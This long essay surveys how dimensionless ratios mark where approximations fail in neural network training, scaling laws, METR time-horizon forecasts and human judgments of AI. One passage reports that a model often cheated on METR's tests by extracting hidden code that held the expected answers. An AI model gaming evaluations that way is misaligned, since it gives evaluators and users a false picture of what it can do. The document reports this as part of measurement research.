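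In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of neural network training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. They want it to be "humble" and its limits to be stated plainly. They expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. So far it is more a research programme than a theory, and they concede that it plays little role in day-to-day training.

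One precedent for such a ratio is the Reynolds number, which combines a fluid's speed, density and viscosity with the width of the pipe it flows through. Engineers use it to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent, even when they can't calculate the turbulent flow.

### Step size times curvature

Suppose a network has one weight, and the loss near its lowest point is a parabola, ½λx². Here x is the weight's distance from its best value and λ is the curvature. The slope is λx, so a step of size η changes x to

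x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

The product ηλ is a dimensionless parameter, because the units of step size and curvature cancel. It alone decides what happens to an error that starts at 1:

| ηλ | Factor per step | Size of error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.005 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 117 |

When the step size multiplied by the curvature is above 2, each step of gradient descent overshoots the minimum by more than the last. A network with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest of these, called the sharpness, determines how large the step size can be.

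Close to the current weights, the loss of a real network is roughly a parabola. Based on this approximation, the standard advice was to keep the step size η below 2 divided by the sharpness, and ideally at half that.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) tracked the sharpness while training networks on all their examples at every step. The sharpness rose until η times the sharpness reached 2, and that product then stayed at or just above 2. In one run η was 0.01, so the limit was a sharpness of 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights swung back and forth by growing amounts, as the parabola predicts, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. But training did not diverge, and the loss went on falling unevenly for the rest of the run.

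Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern in many kinds of network, including a small language model. When they cut the step size partway through a run, the limit rose from 200 to 300, and the sharpness climbed again until it reached the new limit.

Following the standard advice would have taken many more training steps. In one image network, the sharpness rises from 6.3 to about 2,228 if the steps are extremely small, and staying below the limit throughout would take at least 16,622 steps. Training took 329 steps with a step size of 0.16, for which the limit is a sharpness of 12.5. The parabola stops being a good approximation at 2, but training can continue past that point.

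*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) gives the current explanation, which uses the next term in the series. When the weights bounce between the walls of a narrow valley, the loss at a distance x from the middle is about ½Sx² above the valley floor, where S is the sharpness. Training lowers the loss, so the weights also drift towards wider parts of the valley, where S is smaller. This drift grows with x², so it is negligible for small swings and strong for large ones.

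If y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, then each step changes x and y roughly as follows:

x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − ½βx²)

α is how fast training raises the sharpness when there are no swings, and β is how strongly the swings lower it. When y is positive, the swings grow. Once x exceeds √(2α/β), y starts to fall, and when y becomes negative, the swings shrink and the cycle starts again. Damian and colleagues point out that similar equations describe populations of predators and prey. The parabola predicts swings that grow without limit, but a term it leaves out prevents this, much as the W boson stopped the impossible growth in Fermi's theory.

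Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged out the swings and derived an equation for the smoothed path of the weights. The equation closely matched the training of six kinds of small network. It became less accurate for larger steps, for networks whose formulas have sharp corners, and after very large spikes. They found these limits by experiment and have no ratio for predicting when a step is too large. Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness rises.

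### Does the limit hold for language models?

Developers train large language models on a different batch of text at each step, usually with momentum, which carries part of the previous steps into the next one. Even if every step used all the examples, a common momentum setting of 0.9 would raise the limit from 2 to 3.8, according to the formula in Cohen and colleagues. Training on batches makes it harder to state a fixed limit, because the curvature varies from one batch to the next.

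Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested the approximation directly. They took snapshots of language models with up to 787 million weights at more than 3,000 points in over 100 training runs. At each point, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation (the parabola's equivalent for many weights) and simulated further training at various step sizes.

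They first had to deal with a failure that no step size can prevent. In some directions the loss curves downwards, so λ is negative and 1 − ηλ is greater than one for any positive η. The approximation then always diverges, although the real training doesn't. After the early part of training, this downward curvature was at most about a tenth of the largest upward curvature, but even a small ratio can produce a large error because the error compounds. If the downward curvature is only 1% of the upward one and training is at the limit of 2, the error grows by 2% per step, which multiplies it by about 20,000 in 500 steps.

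After Cai and colleagues corrected for this, the largest stable step size was often close to the one in use. In one example, the approximation stayed stable at the actual step size and diverged at 1.2 times that. But training moved away from the limit when the step size became small enough or the batches were small. One large step size was on average about ten times the estimated limit. Training still ran, but steps that large led to a higher final loss.

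Larger models may behave similarly. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports rising sharpness in a model with 7 billion weights. As with the Knudsen number in gases, researchers learned when the simple description fails by comparing it with something more accurate, in this case the training itself.

### Lazy and rich training

Another approximation treats a network's output as a linear function of its weights. Whether this works depends partly on the output scale α, which multiplies the network's output.

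A toy network has one weight w and an output of α(w² − 1). It starts at w = 1, where its output is 0, and the target is 1. Near the start, the output is close to the straight line 2α(w − 1), which reaches the target at w = 1 + 1/(2α). The table shows how accurate this estimate of w is.

| Multiplier α | κ | Weight from the straight line | True output at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 |
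| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 0.017 | 1.017 | 1.008 |

The number κ comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*:

κ = (distance from first output to target) × (curvature of output) / (slope of output)²

The curvature and slope here describe how the output changes with the weights. In the toy network, κ is 1/(2α), and the relative error of the straight-line approximation is exactly half of κ. When κ is much less than one, the output can reach the target after a tiny change in the weights, so the slopes barely change during training. Researchers call this lazy training. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the network's features, which are the patterns in the data that its inner parts respond to.

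Researchers can estimate κ before training begins, whereas engineers cannot estimate the local Knudsen number in advance. A small κ implies lazy training, but a large κ does not rule it out.

Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a student network learns to copy a teacher network. The teacher had three neurons, the simple units that make up a network, and the student had 200. With a multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew a lot and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved and did not gather around those directions.

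The difference affects how well a network handles new examples. In a version with 100-dimensional inputs, Chizat and colleagues made training lazier by starting from larger weights, and the student did worse on new examples, ending up no better than the straight-line approximation. Image-recognition networks also got worse as they became lazier, so Chizat and colleagues thought it unlikely that lazy training explains neural networks' successes. The approximation has a clear domain of validity, but many networks people want to understand seem to be outside it. Fine-tuning, a further round of training that adapts a finished model, may be an exception. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that it is nearly lazy in language models.

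### Depth divided by width

A neural network's depth L is its number of layers, and its width n is the number of neurons in each layer. The mathematics gets much easier if n is infinite, but with the usual scaling, the features of such a network don't change during training, which is called lazy training.

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin start from that infinite width and add corrections for finite width, as physicists do in an effective theory. One might expect the size of the corrections to depend on 1/n. But small effects build up from layer to layer, so the relevant ratio is

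r = L/n

If r is zero, the neurons don't interact, and in this theory the network is not really deep however many layers it has. If r is small but not zero, the first correction describes the trained network's output accurately. If r is too large, the network is hard to train and the theory no longer describes it well.

A network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons has an r of 0.01. If the coefficients are near one, the first correction is about 1% and the second about 0.01%. With 100 layers of 200 neurons, r is 0.5 and the second correction is half the first, so stopping after the first correction would be a poor choice.

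Roberts explains in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) that the infinite-width theory is simple because it has no interactions, which also limits its usefulness. The corrections add feature learning but complicate the analysis.

A value of r that is safe for one design may not be safe for another. Many modern networks have residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer unchanged. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin find that these connections raise the best value of r, so deeper networks become easier to train and describe. Simon and colleagues find that very deep networks with these connections can behave in two different ways, depending on how strongly each layer's contribution shrinks as the depth grows. It isn't yet clear which of the two behaviors is more important.

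### Small networks as wind-tunnel models

Engineers can test a small model of a car in a wind tunnel because the pattern of airflow depends on the Reynolds number rather than size alone. A one-tenth model in ordinary air needs ten times the wind speed to match the real car's Reynolds number.

Developers of large networks have a similar reason to experiment on small ones, since trying many step sizes on a very large model would cost too much. But with standard settings, the best step size gets smaller as a network gets wider, so the best value for a small network is too high for a large one.

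Suppose a training method changes every weight by about the same amount, δ, at each step. A neuron adds up signals from n others, and if the weight changes all shift its total in the same direction, the total changes by about nδ. To keep this change the same at any width, δ must be proportional to 1/n, so a network twice as wide needs half the step size. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, applies this kind of reasoning to every layer. It also sets the size of the starting weights and of the output so that features still change in very wide networks, which keeps training rich instead of lazy.

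In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang and colleagues used μP to transfer settings from small networks to large ones. The best base step size, which μP then adjusts for width, stayed nearly constant across language models of different widths. Developers could therefore find it on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train.

A wind tunnel test can also mislead if it matches one ratio but not another. If the car travels at 30 metres per second, the one-tenth model needs wind at 300 metres per second. That is close to the speed of sound, where air compresses and flows differently, so engineers must match the ratio of wind speed to sound speed too. μP has a similar problem with the length of training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that the transfer works mainly early in training. For the transfer to last longer, developers must also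 adjust weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights.

Wind tunnel testing has a firmer basis, however, because the equations for the model and the real car are the same if all the relevant ratios match. The theory behind μP describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it doesn't fully explain why the transfer works so well at practical widths. Later studies suggest that a few statistics that largely determine the best settings stop changing at modest widths.

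Developers also transfer much less from small versions to large ones than engineers do. Engineers can test a scale model in a wind tunnel to work out how much drag the real car will have. Developers can use a small network to find the step size for a large one, but knowing the step size doesn't let them predict what the large network will be able to do.

### From training to behaviour

All of these ratios concern how training proceeds or how well an approximation matches it. Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics mostly describes coarse totals and averages, such as the loss. The best-known regularities of this kind are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power.

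An average can hide the behaviour that people worry about. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a model's loss on those requests rises from 2 to 10. This raises its average loss by only 0.00008. Nobody would notice that in a training curve, even if the model now gave disastrous answers to those requests.

The distinction between lazy and rich training is more closely related to behaviour in new situations. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) trained networks on a simple logical task and held back one region of the inputs. Only the rich networks gave correct answers there. This is a reason to prefer rich training, but the researchers chose the task and knew the right answers, so the result can't show how a rich network will handle an unfamiliar request from a user.

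The link from the step size to behaviour is also missing. Cohen and colleagues showed that larger steps act like a stronger penalty on sharpness, but they say their theory does not explain how that penalty affects what a network learns.

The standard advice about step size is probably the closest thing here to an intuition with a measured limit. Experts had a sensible rule based on an approximation, and researchers found the value of ηλ at which the approximation fails. People also judge that a chatbot will handle a legal question well, or that a far more capable system would be harmless. Those judgments don't rely on any approximation involving ηλ, κ or L/n, so these ratios can't be used to find where the judgments stop being reliable.

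### Is a theory of training worth having?

Some sceptics point out that able people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that neural networks have only recently succeeded in practice, so there are many new regularities to explain and far more people working on them. They add that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This is a fair reason not to give up, but weak evidence that the search will succeed.

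Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are primitive next to large language models. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of the whole model is far off, but say that partial theories are already useful, and μP supports this claim. Some people want a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues answer that both are necessary, because what a network learns depends on the structure of its data and on how training picks up that structure.

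Simon and colleagues argue that people who want to oversee AI systems, rather than trust the systems to police themselves, will need a theory that humans can read. This is their better reply to those who doubt that people should bother developing one, since AI may understand itself first. Their other reply is that human experts will probably stay involved in the breakthroughs, but they offer little evidence for that forecast.

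The most important objection for judgments about AI is that people care about a model's high-level behaviour, which a theory of weights and steps is too detailed to show. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect all three to be necessary, but say learning mechanics is the furthest from psychology. They hope the study of mechanisms will connect the other two, but it is still largely qualitative.

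## Can scaling laws show where forecasts of AI ability fail?

**Scaling laws** are fitted formulas for a model's loss. They leave out individual weights and training steps, which make a theory too detailed to show what a finished model can do. Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to build, and others use them to argue about how capable future systems will be.

Developers calculate a language model's loss on text it was not trained on. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical p of about 14%.

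Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used formula in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues chose E, A, B, α and β to fit their results. They found an α of 0.34, so multiplying the number of weights by ten divides the second term by about 2.2.

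"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) fitted its formula for loss to more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found similar laws in 2020 for models with from under a thousand to 1.5 billion weights. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

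### Why a fitted law has no breakdown scale

Simon and colleagues list scaling laws alongside the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke. People found all of these as patterns in data before anyone could explain them. Kepler's third law relates the length of a planet's year to the size of its orbit. Newton later showed that the relation also depends slightly on the planet's mass divided by the Sun's, which is about 0.001 for Jupiter. Kepler's law contains no masses, so Kepler had no reason to check that ratio.

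Scaling laws are at a similar stage. Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why loss follows a power law, and that no theory can reliably predict the exponents from the data and the network's design. The laws also apply only within a family of similar designs.

A scaling law looks a little like the series in an effective theory. Physicists can estimate where an effective theory breaks down because they know what kind of term comes next in the series and can estimate its size. Nobody knows the next term in a scaling law, so the formula alone gives no estimate of the scale at which it breaks down.

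One can still see how much a prediction depends on the fit. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, read many of Hoffmann's data points off a chart and fitted the same formula again. They got an E of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and different values for the other constants. The two versions give these losses:

| Weights | Tokens | Original fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|---|
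| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.80 | 1.88 |

The fits differ most in the last row, which is far outside the data. The original fit gives a loss of 1.80 there, but according to the second fit no model of any size could get below 1.82.

Two fitted laws can also contradict each other. Kaplan and colleagues had one law for how loss falls with computing power and another for how low it can go with a given amount of text. At roughly a trillion weights and a trillion tokens, the first law starts to predict a lower loss than the second allows, so they concluded that their laws must fail by that point. They thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. As with Fermi's theory, the contradiction gave only an upper bound on where the laws fail. Hoffmann and colleagues showed with much smaller models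 that Kaplan's advice on dividing computing power between weights and text was already wrong.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do. Suppose a task requires a model to get 100 steps right. If it gets each step right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing the task |
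|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Someone who tests each model a few hundred times would see almost no successes at 90% or 95%, then what looks like a sudden ability at 99%. In real tasks, a mistake doesn't have to cause failure if the model can notice and fix it, but the same apparent jump can happen whenever success requires many things to go right.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the smaller models' results would not predict it. For example, versions of GPT-3 got almost no problems right on one arithmetic test until they had 13 billion weights. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many such jumps come from how people score the answers. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed cases used one of two scoring rules that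 give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for arithmetic, performance improved smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in the score need not mean a jump inside the model. But someone who uses a model to add up an invoice needs the whole answer to be right, and for that person the ability does appear over a narrow range of model sizes. A smooth score helps with a forecast only if the forecaster knows how to convert it into the result the user needs.

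Small models can sometimes be used to predict a larger model's ability. OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on some programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It did this by averaging the logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the success rate itself. For example, if a task takes 100 independent steps, each with probability p of success, the overall success rate is p¹⁰⁰, which rises suddenly as p approaches 1. Its logarithm, 100 × ln(p), rises gradually. But OpenAI could make these predictions only for problems that the small models solved often enough for it to measure their success rate.

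Forecasts of AI ability seem to fail more often than they succeed. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results and found that small models' performance on a task predicted that of larger models in only 39% of cases. In the other cases, performance jumped, got worse with size, or followed no clear pattern. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. This record is poor compared with that of loss forecasts, although it comes from models much smaller than today's best.

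The formula for loss also fits two competing views of what a smooth fall in loss means for intelligence in general. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that researchers who think of intelligence as a single capacity take scaling laws as evidence of progress towards it, while those who think there are many separate capacities see only improvement on particular tests.

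### Task length as a ratio

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability more directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert takes. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

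METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries each task several times. METR (2026) fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + r^β), where r = (task length) / (time horizon)

The ratio r is dimensionless, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR normally fits a separate β for each model, but a version with one β for all models predicted results on held-out tasks better. In that version, r alone determines the chance of success, which makes it the closest equivalent here to the ratios physicists use.

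In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. The table compares the curve for that β with a model in which every minute of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake.

| r | Fitted curve, β = 0.6 | Same risk every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 93% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
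| 10 | 20% | 0.1% |

The fitted curve falls much more slowly, probably because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A small r is therefore much less reassuring than a small v/c. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, the model still fails one time in five. If a user can accept only a 1% failure rate, the curve limits Opus 4.6 to tasks of about 20 seconds. That figure is doubtful, because METR doesn't have enough very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately, and models sometimes fail very easy tasks that they should pass according to the curve.

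Those failures can also distort the curve elsewhere. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This made the curve steeper, so its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results were strictly better.

### How fast has the horizon grown?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which has longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

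Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's earlier estimate for models since 2023 was a doubling every 129 days, with a plausible range of 104 to 158 days. Over a year, that range implies growth by a factor of 5 to 11.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every horizon, for example, leaves the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would change if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check with the public data.

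People have also tried to forecast horizons before METR measures them. Donahue used 14 earlier models to relate general test scores to horizons, and predicted 16 hours for Claude Mythos (*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, 2026). METR later estimated that an early version's horizon was above 16 hours, but METR had too few long tasks to say how far above, so nobody could properly check whether the forecast was good.

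Another forecast clearly failed. *Think Fast* measured time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT). Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. Astra was much better than earlier models at tasks that need several steps of reasoning in a row.

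### One model, many horizons

GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a work week on METR's tasks, which is 60 to 160 times as long as its probable horizon without written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different tasks. METR also expects a single model's horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. METR's main tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

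Models do worse when the work is messier. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its general index of ability.

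*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the horizons Naam estimates from general test scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may exist because the companies' staff give models tasks that nobody could finish, while METR picks tasks with a known solution. But even a much smaller gap would matter to someone deciding which tasks to delegate to a model.

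Engineers had the same difficulty with a single Knudsen number for a whole flow, so they turned to local ones. The equivalent for AI would be a separate time horizon for each kind of work. METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields, but the method requires longer tasks to be harder for AI, which is barely true in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give video understanding and a broad range of economically relevant tasks as examples in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

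Nguyen and Fithian found a smaller version of this problem in METR's software tasks. They reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length, instead of assuming a straight line. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did.

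### Running out of long tasks

METR can identify fairly precisely where its older set of tasks stops giving reliable measurements. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and that METR warned that estimates above that length are unreliable. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours. METR (2026) measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

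Cheating makes this worse. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model often exploited faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depends on how one counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours |

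The plausible range for the middle figure is 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The same month, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Longer tasks, like those in the November update, extend this limit. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between length and difficulty must continue beyond the present range. It could flatten again or become much steeper. They propose plotting each task's difficulty for AI against the time it takes humans, which would show such a change once models have tried the new tasks.

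### Could anyone see a breakdown coming?

A breakdown in a scaling law for loss would be easy to recognise, because a new model's loss would differ from the formula's prediction by more than the usual scatter. A developer could train several models of increasing size and stop if the errors started to grow in one direction. This would give some warning before the largest and most expensive run, but only if the problem begins at a smaller size.

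A success rate that departs from the curve fitted to smaller models would be a sign that the forecast for a particular task has failed. When small models almost never succeed, there are too few successes to fit a curve. A tester could look for partial successes or run tens of thousands of attempts, but the results of Lourie and colleagues suggest that this will often not be enough.

A change in the time-horizon trend would take months to show. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every 4 months and slows to doubling every 8. After t months, a forecast from the old trend would be too high by a factor of 2^(t/8). METR says that its choice of tasks alone often leaves an uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction. The forecast's error would take eight months to grow that large.

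A recent speed-up also took about a year to establish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report on Anthropic from November 2026. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

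It can also be unclear whether a trend has broken. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as a degree does for temperature. A jump from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon might look like a sudden acceleration even if the models had only crossed a range where longer tasks are no harder. This objection applies less to someone who cares about the tasks themselves, because for them a forecast fails if the model cannot do the tasks it was predicted to do.

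The most useful advance warning that a forecast may fail is disagreement between curves that fit the existing data about equally well. The two versions of Hoffmann's formula give similar predictions for models like those in the data but diverge beyond that range. METR tried a range of reasonable curves for Opus 4.6, then the strongest model it had measured, and got 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that varied by a factor of 2. The estimates generally varied less for weaker models, which had more tasks near their limits. A user could pick a tolerance and stop trusting the forecast where the curves differ by more than that. But every curve extends the pattern of past models, so all of them could give similar forecasts and still be wrong if developers find a better way to train models.

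## When do people misjudge AI systems, and can the errors be predicted?

Most people judge an AI system by what they have seen similar systems do, because they have no fitted curve to consult. Psychologists have studied when such judgments can be trusted, often in fields with no formula to check them against.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other experts whose quick judgments were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuitive judgment. The environment must be regular enough to contain cues that reliably predict outcomes, and the judge must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

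Some nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

This criterion concerns the judge's situation and requires no theory of what is being judged. For example, some of the cues the nurses used were not yet in the medical literature. In physics, by contrast, engineers needed a more accurate theory of gases to find where the simpler one failed. Psychologists seem to widely accept the general idea, and Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. But the criterion is rough and gives no number at which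 a judgment stops being reliable.

Kahneman and Klein also warned that people can't tell their good intuitions from their bad ones by how sure they feel. That matters for the Moorean argument about AI, which starts from how unbelievable a conclusion seems.

### Does AI give people a fair chance to learn?

A system can behave irregularly even when nobody has changed it. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve language models as tools for automating medical assessments and ran each one three times. Several were flawless on one run and failed outright on another. People can still develop skill when chance is involved, as poker players do, but they need more practice, because a system that fails one time in 20 will get through 20 tasks without an error about 36% of the time.

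Feedback varies with the task. A programmer who runs code often finds out within seconds whether it works. Someone who asks a legal question may never find out whether the answer was right, and may count a convincing mistake as a success. Kahneman and Klein describe an extreme case of misleading feedback, in which a physician's hunches about who was about to develop typhoid often came true because he checked them by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected the patients.

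Even professionals who have just used an AI tool can misjudge whether it saved them time. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a randomised experiment with experienced software developers, published by METR in 2025. The developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, and afterwards still believed that the tools had saved them time. Those tools are now old, but the developers' mistake was about their own working speed.

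AI systems also change much faster than most things people learn to judge. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found experts did better when the things they judged stayed the same. Someone who uses a model for two hours every working day gets about 170 hours of practice in four months, and by then a new version may have replaced it. Becoming a chess master takes roughly 10,000 hours, though a child learns to tell dogs from cats in far less.

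Experience with an older AI system can still help if the new version makes the same kinds of mistakes less often, but it misleads when the pattern of mistakes changes. Early language models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers with 50 digits, and people began to trust them with arithmetic. But some of those models failed when a user typed "Add 3913 and 92", even though they answered correctly when the user typed "3913 + 92 =".

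A person can also be a good judge of one thing and a poor judge of something closely related. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with accounts receivable but much less skilled at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is normal among professionals. They add that experts often get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments but very little on long-term ones, and that long-term political forecasters have almost no usable cues. An engineer who can guess which bugs today's model will miss has therefore not shown any skill at judging what a far more capable system would do. This is true whether the engineer finds the idea of disaster absurd or obvious.

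### How people generalise from one answer to another

People usually see a system answer a few questions and then guess how it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this generalisation from some answers to others the human generalisation function. It gives a person's belief that a system will get one question right, once that person has seen how it answered another.

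Each participant in their survey first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The team collected 18,972 examples across 79 tasks, which ranged from school subjects and law to reasoning puzzles.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimates. People were more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one, and more likely when the two questions seemed related. A small language model trained on the examples could predict from the text which pairs would change people's beliefs, with an AUROC of 0.81. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, it would rank them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

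Vafa and colleagues use a hypothetical example to explain why a more capable model can do worse when people use it. One model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Users quickly see that the first model is limited and give it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. They assume the second can do any mathematics. If they ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong.

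To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared the answers of eight models with people's expectations, as estimated by their predictor. The score for each question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model gets the question right and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the person's belief that it will. The number α says how much a mistake matters compared with a missed opportunity. With an α of 1, a person should use the model when they are at least 50% sure of it, and with an α of 99, when they are at least 99% sure. These are four of the eight models:

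| Model | Score when 50% sure is enough | Score when 99% sure is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

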